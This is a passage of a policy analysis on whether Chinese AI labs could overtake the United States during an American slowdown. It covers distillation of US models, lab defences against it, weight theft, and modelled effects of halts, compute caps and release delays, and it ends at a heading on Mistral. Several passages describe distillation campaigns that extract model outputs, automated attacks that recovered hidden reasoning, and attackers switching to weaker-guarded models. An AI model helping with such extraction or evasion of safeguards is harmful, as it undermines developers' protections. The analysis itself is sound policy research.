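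The campaigns all targeted models on general sale, not the restricted Mythos. Rivals can't copy the outputs of a model that hasn't been released. The campaigns also concentrated on coding, according to ChinaTalk, which thinks this is where China has gained most from following the United States and where it is closest to catching up. Coding is more relevant to a slowdown than most skills because a model that programs well can help develop its successor.

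Two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had systematically mined American frontier models since 2024. The models included ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs from American models and get around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

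China's Commerce Ministry replied that the official American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). After the June accusation, the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Tian pointed out that distillation is standard practice across the industry and called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder." Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper.

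Training on American models is common, and the dispute is mostly about permission. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that the three leading American companies regarded the campaigns as breaches of their terms of service. The Hindustan Times article says few Chinese researchers think the practice is wrong, since American companies built their own models from text they took freely from the internet.

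Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation, but there is also evidence from other sources. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, although they could have picked up some of that from chatbot text on the web. Better evidence comes from ByteDance, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division in July from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation "essentially merely replicates Claude's existing capabilities", a remark that would make little sense if Chinese laboratories weren't doing it.

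It is much less clear how much the campaigns improved Chinese models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined Anthropic's account of how the three companies accused in February had used Claude, and judged the actual impact to be "very mixed." A lot of distillation is routine work that many models can do, such as cleaning up existing data. The article also notes that the companies may have used Claude in ways that Anthropic didn't detect, so the counts could be too low as well as a poor guide to the benefit.

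### How many months copying is worth

ChinaTalk describes how IFP turned the evidence into an estimate:

1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China. IFP calibrated this figure against the limited evidence available, including DeepSeek's experiments.

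That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI observes. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the first two steps.

Each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed, so the expected lead should grow with the number of times the American advantage doubles. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, which means each doubling adds 3.25 months to the expected lead. If the true advantage were eight to one, the expected lead would be about 10 months, and a seven-month gap would leave only about three months to attribute to distillation. That remainder would be about nine months at 32 to one, and almost nothing at five to one, the AI Futures Project's ratio for all AI compute in the two countries. The ratio between leading laboratories is hard to measure because companies don't publish how many chips they have or rent.

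In the second step, IFP treats American and Chinese laboratories as equally good at turning compute into capability. Some of the progress IFP credits to copying is Chinese researchers' own work if they get more out of each chip than American researchers do. If they get less, China would need even more outside help to stay as close as it has.

The third step relies on a large extrapolation. DeepSeek's experiments measured gains in test scores for small models that learned from a much stronger one. IFP had to convert such gains into months of progress for large models near the frontier. The result could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

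The published estimates are nevertheless fairly close to each other:

| Estimate | American compute advantage | Lead now | Lead without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, as described by ChinaTalk | 16 to 1 | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| IFP's August report | 10 to 1 | 8 months | 15 months |
| Saif Khan, Centre for Technology & Statecraft | not stated | 3 to 6 months | almost double |

IFP's two sets of figures aren't fully consistent. At 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold advantage should give a lead of about 11 months, but the August figures imply 15. The August report also attributes its distillation figure to an unnamed "US industry estimate", and American AI companies have an interest in a high number. ChinaTalk says other estimates fall in a similar range but vary quite a lot. Together, the estimates support a benefit of about three to seven months.

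ChinaTalk thinks drafting saves China somewhat more than 6.5 months in total, because drafting includes more than distillation. If ChinaTalk's nine-month estimate of the true American lead is also right, China would be more than 15 months behind without drafting. That is longer than the 13-month gap IFP expects from compute. The difference could come from better American methods, or one of the figures could be wrong.

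America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* makes a different argument for dependence. The institute, founded by former Trump officials, observes that since early 2025 the best Chinese models have consistently trailed the best American ones by a few months. It thinks a cycle of copying and releasing explains this better than independent innovation does. The steady gap is consistent with dependence but doesn't prove it, because the gap would also appear if the two countries' compute grew at the same rate. A constant ratio of compute gives a constant lead.

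The estimate supports the view that China would lose ground without American models to copy, but even if it is correct, it doesn't show how fast China would progress afterwards. If distillation ended and American companies carried on as before, IFP's figures imply that Chinese models would gradually go from about seven months behind to about 13, and then advance at whatever rate their own compute and ideas allowed. That would be a one-time loss of six months, which is very different from permanently progressing at half speed.

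### Chinese inventions and the effect of scarcity

Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. They have made real inventions, especially in efficiency. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the record a language model keeps in memory of the text it has processed so far. Chan told Congress that Moonshot developed a method that can handle texts of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) with much less compute and memory. Alibaba has greatly reduced the precision of the numbers it uses to store its models' parameters, although some research has found that reducing precision too far makes models worse.

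A shortage of chips may have encouraged this work. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese and American research before and after the export controls of October 2022. After the controls, Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to compressing models and to running and adapting them with less compute. The paper also found that programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, made more copies of Chinese language-model projects to work on around major American policy events. The average rise was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. Both findings are consistent with the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, but they can't prove that the controls caused the changes, since Chinese AI was already growing quickly. More research on efficiency also doesn't necessarily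 produce better results.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether laboratories with little compute can keep up with richer rivals. They can improve algorithms and data faster than those rivals, replicate the rivals' innovations, or train on the outputs of the rivals' models. Epoch AI argues that only faster improvement gives them a chance of overtaking. The other two methods mainly help them catch up, though catching up makes it easier to get ahead later.

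All three narrow the gap only if they help the laboratory with fewer chips more than its rival. If a Chinese company halves the compute needed to train a model and American companies adopt its method, both sides can do twice as much, and a tenfold difference in chips is still tenfold. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's Anson Ho, adds that there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find such methods faster. Anthropic also argues that a shortage of chips slows the search for these methods, and expects this effect to get stronger as AI models do more of the research.

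American companies can easily adopt Chinese companies' work because so much of it is published. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how a Western laboratory legally learned from Moonshot's Kimi when developing its own model, Inkling. It could not have done the same with GPT or Claude, whose owners prohibit that use. Jin and colleagues find that researchers at American companies also work with Chinese models, although American patents hardly mention those models. This openness makes it hard for China to keep the benefits of its inventions to itself. American companies keep more of their inventions secret, so Chinese companies have to copy them or work them out again.

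These arguments suggest that efficiency alone is unlikely to put China ahead, but not that Chinese companies would stop improving without American models. ByteDance's experience is the closest test, because it banned distillation while American companies kept advancing. The Hindustan Times article reports that Zhang acknowledged the company was falling behind as a result. ByteDance can afford to fall behind because it has other large sources of revenue. The ban may also have been political, since The Information reported that the company wanted to avoid angering the White House.

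Zhang's longer-term reason, according to LatePost, was that copying would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it difficult "to truly surpass" the leaders. Liang similarly told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that without more originality China would "forever be a follower." If other companies adopted ByteDance's policy, China would probably lag further behind in the short run, but its progress would depend less on what American laboratories did. An American slowdown could encourage that change by leaving Chinese companies with less to copy. Those companies may one day have no leader to follow, and their years of practice in getting more from each chip would then be useful.

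Automating AI research could make China more or less dependent on American progress. The Hindustan Times article reports that Chinese researchers think recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies used to copying others won't have. But Alibaba allegedly used Claude to build some of its infrastructure, and MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Chinese companies may be able to copy enough to start automating research and then continue without further help.

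### The laboratories' defences

American companies worked much harder to stop distillation during 2026. In early April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A policy centre at Fudan University in Shanghai said this fell outside the forum's stated purpose of research on safety and good practice. The companies also improved their detection and hid more of their models' reasoning.

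Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported large effects from their new safeguards. On 12 October Anthropic said that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less reasoning data because of its new measures, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and it said the safeguards wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand requests. OpenAI ran automated attacks on its own models to try to recover their hidden reasoning. On average, 54% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

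These figures measure whether attackers got reasoning data, not whether Chinese models improved more slowly. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. A 90% cut would leave about 300,000 a day, enough to match DeepSeek's 800,000 examples in under three days. A 99% cut would leave a tenth as many, so matching DeepSeek's total would take almost four weeks. Competing with the best American models takes far more data than that, so either cut could hinder a large campaign.

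Attackers can evade these defences, and Anthropic expects them to. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic's results come from internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the safeguards will last. They probably protect some skills better than others. ChinaTalk thinks hiding a model's reasoning works well for mathematics but less well for coding. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to copy, and that governments may need broader policies. IFP, for example, wants antitrust protection for companies that share information about attacks.

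Defences can still change which models attackers target. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but found the safeguards too difficult to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. If that happened often, Chinese companies would be learning from models several months behind the American frontier, and would fall further behind even if they collected as much data as before.

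This protection costs American companies money. Anthropic says it has turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic, and according to the Hindustan Times article, the possible loss is 5 to 7% of revenue. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive, and some developers have had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions.

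The next Chinese models will be a better test than the companies' own figures. If the defences hold and IFP's estimate is right, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, apart from any effect of the new chip rules. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that DeepSeek is already having trouble with the restrictions. But companies can keep using data they collected before October, so much of the effect may not appear until 2027. The new chip rules will start to affect Chinese models at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown came from the defences and how much from the chip rules.

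### Theft of model weights

Blocking distillation doesn't prevent the theft of a model's weights. A thief who copied them would immediately have all of the model's capabilities, without having to train a student model. IFP agrees with the AI Futures Project that American companies cannot yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing weights. 80,000 Hours thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is doing so now, which could give Beijing more extensive access to American frontier models than Washington has, but its newsletter cites no known theft.

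The seven-month gap between public American and Chinese models is some evidence against widespread theft of model weights on behalf of Chinese companies. If these companies regularly received the weights of the best American models, they could probably release something closer to the frontier. The gap doesn't rule out theft by intelligence agencies, which would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret and use it for hacking or research.

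Securing a data centre is expensive for a laboratory but cheap compared with what the industry spends. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a data centre secure enough to run advanced models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a small pilot and $277 million to $345 million at commercial scale. The commercial-scale cost is less than a thousandth of what the four biggest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. IFP wants the government to build a prototype and agree on security guidelines with industry.

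Theft would matter most if an American company developed a model that could do AI research by itself. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities, and Chinese companies then have to build on them with their own researchers. If China stole the weights of a model that could do the research, it could immediately use that model to develop the next one, and might keep making progress even if the United States had stopped. China would still need chips to run many copies and test the ideas they generated, so its shortage of compute would limit how quickly it could use the stolen model.

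## What different American slowdowns would do

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies completely stopped developing AI. A cap on research would use up the American lead more slowly, longer release delays might not use it up at all, and the safety rules that legislators have discussed most would shorten it by a few days. All these estimates depend on how fast Chinese companies would move with less to copy, which nobody has been able to observe.

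### A full halt

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It expects China to take longer than that to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It concludes that slowing down domestically can gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

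Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The follower advances at a speed of a + δG, where a is the pace of its own research, G is the capability gap between it and the leader, and δ is the share of that gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning "diffusion", which means much the same as "drafting".

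When the leader stops, the gap shrinks, the follower has less left to learn, and it slows down. Let u = δG/a at the moment of the halt, so that u compares what the follower gets from the leader with what it does for itself. Then:

- catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ
- catch-up time divided by raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The second formula assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. If the follower learned almost nothing from the leader, u would be close to zero and a six-month lead would last six months. The more it learned, the longer the lead would last.

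If the raw lead is six months and catching up takes twelve, the ratio is two, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress at first. The follower would close half the gap in under four months but need more than eight for the rest, because it would depend mostly on its own research during that second stretch.

A leader that slows down without stopping does better still. In this example the follower's own research runs at 1/(1 + u) of the leader's old pace, or about a fifth. Diffusion shrinks to nothing as the follower catches up, so a leader that keeps moving at a fifth of its old pace never loses the lead. A leader at half speed would still be three months ahead after a year, and its lead would eventually settle at a little over two months. If the follower kept up its full speed instead, the leader would lose its entire six-month lead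 in that year. But if the leader stopped after a year at half speed, the follower would catch up in about eight months, rather than the twelve it would have needed at the start.

Gan's model can't confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate of a twelve-month catch-up time, because that estimate is one of its inputs. Gan took both the raw lead and the catch-up time from the group, whose figures are judgements, and worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent. The result is also sensitive to the raw lead. If catching up takes a year, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

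Compute estimates offer a partial check on the twelve-month figure. In a fuller version of the model, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. Gan assumes that pace rises with the square root of research compute, so a follower would have that pace with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That looks too low for China. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, so Chinese laboratories would have about 6% of the American compute and a quarter of the American pace. When Gan tried a follower with 27% of the leader's pace, it caught up in 9.1 months. Nine months may therefore be a better guess than twelve, and at a compute ratio of five to one it would be between seven and eight.

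The claim about a fifth of the old pace is less certain than the estimate of the catch-up time. If IFP is right, losing the chance to copy would set Chinese companies back only once. As long as their compute kept growing as fast as America's, they would then advance as fast as American companies do now, and would eventually overtake a leader that had slowed to a fifth of its old pace. Gan's model also fixes the follower's path in advance, so it doesn't account for the Chinese government responding to a halt by pooling its companies' chips.

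ChinaTalk estimates that without American help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States today. This is not a forecast of how long China would take to reach today's American level after a halt.

New restrictions could lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises it from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Both kinds of restriction were taking effect at the end of 2026. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan said that the defences against distillation would be felt sooner, in updates to existing models, while the limits on rented chips would have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind new ones. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations, also cited by VOA, said that the gap between its major releases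 could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Another source said that the rules could push Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Less frequent releases don't necessarily mean that progress slows by the same proportion, but the follower would probably be slower during a halt that began in 2027 than during one that began in 2026.

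### Caps on research

A cap would set American laboratories back less than a halt would, because progress depends only weakly on compute. If 16 times as much compute puts a laboratory 13 months ahead, as IFP estimates, American laboratories would lose about 3.3 months each time a cap halved the compute they could use for research. The table below illustrates that arithmetic and is not a forecast. Its last column assumes that Chinese companies always recover half the lead by copying, as IFP thinks they do now.

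| Research compute American laboratories keep | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| An eighth | 2 to 1 | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |
| A sixteenth | 1 to 1 | none | none |

If copying American models gains Chinese companies a fixed 6.5 months instead of half the lead, the United States would already be level with China once it was down to a quarter of its own research compute. A fixed benefit is hard to believe at that point, though, because Chinese companies can't gain six months by copying models no better than their own.

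Other figures would change the table. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, so each halving of the advantage would shorten the lead by 3.6 to 7.2 months. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is also uncertain. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, a discussion recorded in October 2026, Aqib Zakaria put American compute at more than 30 million H100-equivalents. He estimated that China had about a million in domestically designed chips and could use almost another million in foreign data centres, which makes the ratio about 15 to one. The newsletter's November estimate implies that China has about 6 million, or a ratio of five to one.

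That difference matters a good deal for the AI Futures Project's cap, which lets companies use at most 5% of their compute to make models more capable. Gan assumes that a laboratory at full speed uses half its compute this way, so the cap would be a tenfold cut. If Chinese laboratories kept using half of theirs, American laboratories would need ten times as much total compute to match them in compute for capabilities research. With 16 times as much, American laboratories would still have more research compute, and with five times as much, they would have half as much as Chinese laboratories. The AI Futures Project thinks the safety research it requires would also improve capabilities, by the same amount as using another 5% of compute for capabilities research. Including that effect, American laboratories would need five times as much total compute to match Chinese ones.

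Gan's own limit is much lower. A leader that used a constant 0.86% of its compute for capability research would stay ahead indefinitely, while one that used 0.5% could lose the lead after about 20 months. The limit is this low because the model assumes a very weak follower. With IFP's ratio, the same formula gives about 3%.

Chip controls could offset part of a cap. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, IFP thinks rented chips supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If Washington cut off both completely, China would lose a little under half its compute. By the table's arithmetic, that is worth nearly three months, almost enough to offset a cap that halved American research compute. However, complete enforcement is unlikely, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia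 chips.

A cap also becomes riskier the longer it lasts. China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines, the more advanced kind of deep ultraviolet machine, a year in 2024 and 2025. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft argues that imports at that rate could bring China close to or level with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. A cap that halved American laboratories' research compute would leave them well ahead if they started with 16 times as much as Chinese laboratories, but it would erase their advantage if they started with only twice as much.

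### Release delays

Delaying releases would keep new American models from Chinese companies that copy them, while American research continued at the same pace. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, learning from American models saves China about six months. If American companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries' best models might hardly change.

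ChinaTalk estimates that the best American models on sale are about two months behind the most advanced models in American laboratories, and that the best Chinese models on sale are about nine months behind them. If American companies delayed releases by another six months, their best models on sale would be about eight months behind. Unless Chinese companies also slowed down, their models would then be only about a month behind the best American models on sale, and many people would conclude that China had caught up. The American laboratories' actual lead would still be about nine months, or more if Chinese development had slowed.

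A delay can widen the lead by only a limited amount. By ChinaTalk's figures, even ending drafting completely would set China back only about seven months. Delay beyond that point would hurt American companies' sales without slowing China any further.

Delaying a model's release would probably work best for coding. A company can hide a model's reasoning from customers but not its actions, because most of the tools it uses to edit files and run tests are on the customer's machine. Chinese companies can collect those actions, check the resulting code by running it, and train on whatever works. The only sure way to stop this is to keep the model off the market. Spies could still steal the weights, and they would have more time to do so if the company held the model back longer.

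Tang Jie of Zhipu thinks part of the American lead is already hidden because the United States has many models it has not released. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes him as saying that the gap "may in fact be widening" for this reason. His company competes with those models, so he has no obvious reason to overstate how good they are, although talk of a widening gap benefits a Chinese founder who wants more government support.

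China's experience suggests that delaying releases can also slow development. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes how Chinese companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and handled the first approvals. He says the wait "genuinely slowed things down." Those companies were waiting for permission to enter a new market, however, while American companies would still be earning money from their earlier models and could use a held-back model in their own research.

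### Safety rules that add work

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of testing requirements like those in the California and New York bills. He put the annual budgets of two non-profits that do similar tests at about $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a large company to do its own testing. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would be about a thousandth of that. People who work at AI laboratories told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He added another 1% for rules that might come next, such as requirements for independent audits and chips that report their location.

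An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. That is a loss of three to six days under either IFP's or Alexander's own conversion from compute to time.

He accepts that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there could be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% would double the cost of training, which would halve compute and mean a loss of about three months. But selling chips to China could do more damage. IFP projected that the United States would add 10 to 31 times as much compute as China in 2026, depending on smuggling, but only about twice as much if it sold China advanced chips. If the ratio of the two countries' total compute also fell from ten to two, the loss would be about seven and a half months.

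Alexander isn't sure that safety rules would slow the United States relative to China. California's law requires companies to report how they protect their models' weights, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He worries more about laws such as Colorado's, which requires yearly assessments from any school, hospital or business that uses AI to make decisions. Such laws could discourage people from using AI at all, and he thinks China is strongest in putting AI to use.

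In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) goes further, arguing that good regulation often helps innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental law. One review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This finding supports Alexander's view of modest safety rules, but it is little evidence about the effects of a law that takes away most of a company's research compute.

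A rule that makes developers wait should be judged by what it delays and for how long, rather than by its cost. If a company must finish a month of tests before it can continue training a model, it loses about a month of progress on that model, even if the tests are cheap. If the tests delay only the release, the company loses sales, and Chinese companies have to wait a month longer to copy the model.

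### If AI does more of the research

All of these estimates are in months, and American AI now improves more in a month than it used to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that number very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

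At that speed, a six-month lead equals more than eleven months of progress at the earlier pace. A Chinese programme that had not accelerated would need that long to reach the same point, even if the end of copying did not slow it down. It is hard to tell whether Chinese companies have accelerated too. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up at Anthropic is clear only when the data include unreleased models, so comparisons of public models would miss much of it.

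By METR's numbers, if a law cut Anthropic's current pace in half, the company would still improve its models almost as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, when China was already staying within months of the frontier. If a law banned the use of AI in research altogether, Anthropic would lose a little under 40% of its pace, assuming METR's 80% figure is right. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would slow Anthropic less than a ban, since older models also help, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days would slow it even less. All three would slow it more if AI took over more of the work.

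OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports how well the company's models have predicted text during pretraining, and shows a steep improvement in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. But it thinks AI could produce a rapid run of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently has in mathematics. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement.

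If such an avalanche came, it could help either side. American companies have far more chips for running AI researchers and testing their ideas, so automation should make their advantage in compute more valuable. But OpenAI's post says that researchers in this field have often missed simple insights for years, and a simple insight is easy to copy once it leaks. Anthropic evidently worries about this. It removed much of the evidence from METR's report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

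Gan's model shows why the timing of a slowdown would matter so much. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, but half of the progress comes in the last three. A follower six months behind would have made less than a third of the progress when the leader finished. A leader that slowed down near the end would give up this advantage when it was growing fastest.

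The AI Futures Project nevertheless wants most of the slowing to happen late, when the danger is greatest and AI can do more of the safety research. Gan finds that this can backfire if the follower keeps racing:

| American policy | Shortest catch-up time along the way | Chance of a catastrophe in either country |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.9 months | 80% |
| Twelve-month halt with safety research | none | 29% |
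| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 4.5 months | 41% |
| Only older models may help with research | 3.9 months | 87% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 1.5 months | 97% |

The United States keeps at least a narrow lead in every row. The last two policies slow American development late, so the follower can almost catch up when both countries' systems are at their most dangerous. The percentages are based on the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% risk for American development at full speed, and they assume that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from both. Without that second assumption, the chance of a catastrophe is between 86% and 99% for all five policies. The catch-up times are more useful here because they don't depend on how dangerous AI is.

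The AI Futures Project expects that under the rule about older models, companies would release models to the public before they could use them in their own research, and thinks this would help society adapt. But it would also let Chinese companies use an American model for research, or distil it, for months before its maker was allowed to. Anthropic has already accused Alibaba of using Claude for research on model design. Delaying public release by the same amount of time would close most of this gap, but the public would lose early access to new models.

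### Where customers, researchers and money would go

American companies could keep selling their existing models when a slowdown began, so they would not lose their customers immediately. A cap on research compute might even help them at first. Gan assumes that a laboratory at full speed has 45% of its compute left for customers, and the AI Futures Project's cap would raise that to at least 70%. Companies could then serve 50% more customers or charge less. Chinese companies would struggle to match this while they were short of chips.

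The trouble would come later, as Chinese models caught up. Some customers switch readily. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* found that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. But OpenRouter lets programmers choose among many companies' models, so its users are probably more willing to switch than a hospital or a bank. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes how cheaper Chinese models could take over much of the market in developing countries if Western companies retreated to expensive products and government contracts. That scenario involves a financial crash in which American companies run out of money, whereas a slowdown would leave them with both money and chips.

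ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to cost American laboratories revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, so they can gain users without earning much. 80,000 Hours says the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes them weak competitors now. If they could find chips to buy with the money, even a small shift in revenue could matter, because a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would roughly double theirs.

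Researchers would probably move less than customers. Qian argues that even if the United States began to lose talent, the loss would be too slow to affect the frontier during a period of pacing. Chinese-born researchers made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so it would hurt the country if many of them returned to China. But Chinese laboratories pay far less and have less compute for experiments. A strict cap would narrow the compute gap, since researchers at American companies would also have to wait for chips. Those who wanted to keep working at the frontier might leave, while others could move to the safety research that the cap required. China also has trouble keeping people, and a Shanghai investor told Mint that Chinese engineers might follow the computing power abroad.

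A slowdown's most lasting effect could be on investment. According to Chan, Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than Alibaba plans to spend in three years. Companies build on that scale partly because they expect to train and sell much stronger models. If they thought a cap would last for years, they might build fewer data centres, and the American advantage in compute would shrink. Gan leaves out this effect by assuming that compute doubles every six months whatever the policy.

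Chinese laboratories would have trouble taking advantage of a fall in American investment. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable, and according to Mint they must keep releasing new models to raise money. With fewer American models to copy and fewer chips to train on, they would have less to show investors. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can fund development from their other businesses, so a long American slowdown would probably favour them over the start-ups. Even so, Tencent's president has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, and Alibaba's chief executive has warned that his company's shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years.

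## France and the rest of Europe

Europe would probably keep developing AI if the United States slowed down, because its governments want AI that Washington can't switch off. Europe is much less likely to take the lead. France has spare electricity and a serious AI developer, Mistral, but Europe's planned data centres depend on American chips, and most of the largest won't open before 2028.

### What France has promised and built

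At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, investors promised €109 billion for AI in France. Companies pledged another €93 billion to 71 French projects shortly before France hosted the G7 in June 2026. Up to €75 billion of that came from the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026). SoftBank plans 5 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres, with the first 3.1 GW in northern France.

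France has built far less than this. In January 2026 the government estimated that planned data centres were seeking 28.6 GW, but only 5.8 GW had both a site and a committed grid connection, according to Médias24's *En France, l'arrivée d'énormes centres de données bouscule les territoires*. Operators had planned work on 26 of the 63 sites the government had identified, LeMagIT's *Datacenters pour l’IA* reports.

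The industry's own trade body, France Datacenter, forecasts even less. Its *Plaidoyer pour un numérique utile, responsable et ancré dans les territoires* (2026) puts the capacity of French data centres of all kinds at 714 megawatts (MW) in 2024 and about 2.3 GW by 2030, with 35 to 40% of the 2030 total, or less than 1 GW, for AI. The forecast dates from May, so it probably leaves out SoftBank's plans. For comparison, a single Microsoft site in the United States is due to reach 3.3 GW in 2027.

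President Macron tells investors that France has plenty of nuclear power. The country produces 96 terawatt-hours a year more than it uses, about ten times what its data centres consume, according to Journal du Net's *La puissance électrique des data centers franciliens pourrait être multipliée*. That surplus averages about 11 GW over the year. But the think tank The Shift Project warned in November that it could disappear by 2035 as transport, heating and industry switch to electricity.

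The more immediate problem is getting electricity to the data centres. A new grid connection takes five to seven years. In the most crowded areas around Paris it can take nine, which is longer than getting permits and constructing the building (Loupia 2026, *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France*). Some applicants are speculators who hope to resell land with a promised power supply. The grid operator, RTE, plans to propose new rules in January 2027 that would let it favour the soundest projects over the earliest applicants. Even so, a French company that applied for a connection on the first day of a year-long American slowdown would probably still be waiting when the slowdown ended.

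### Mistral

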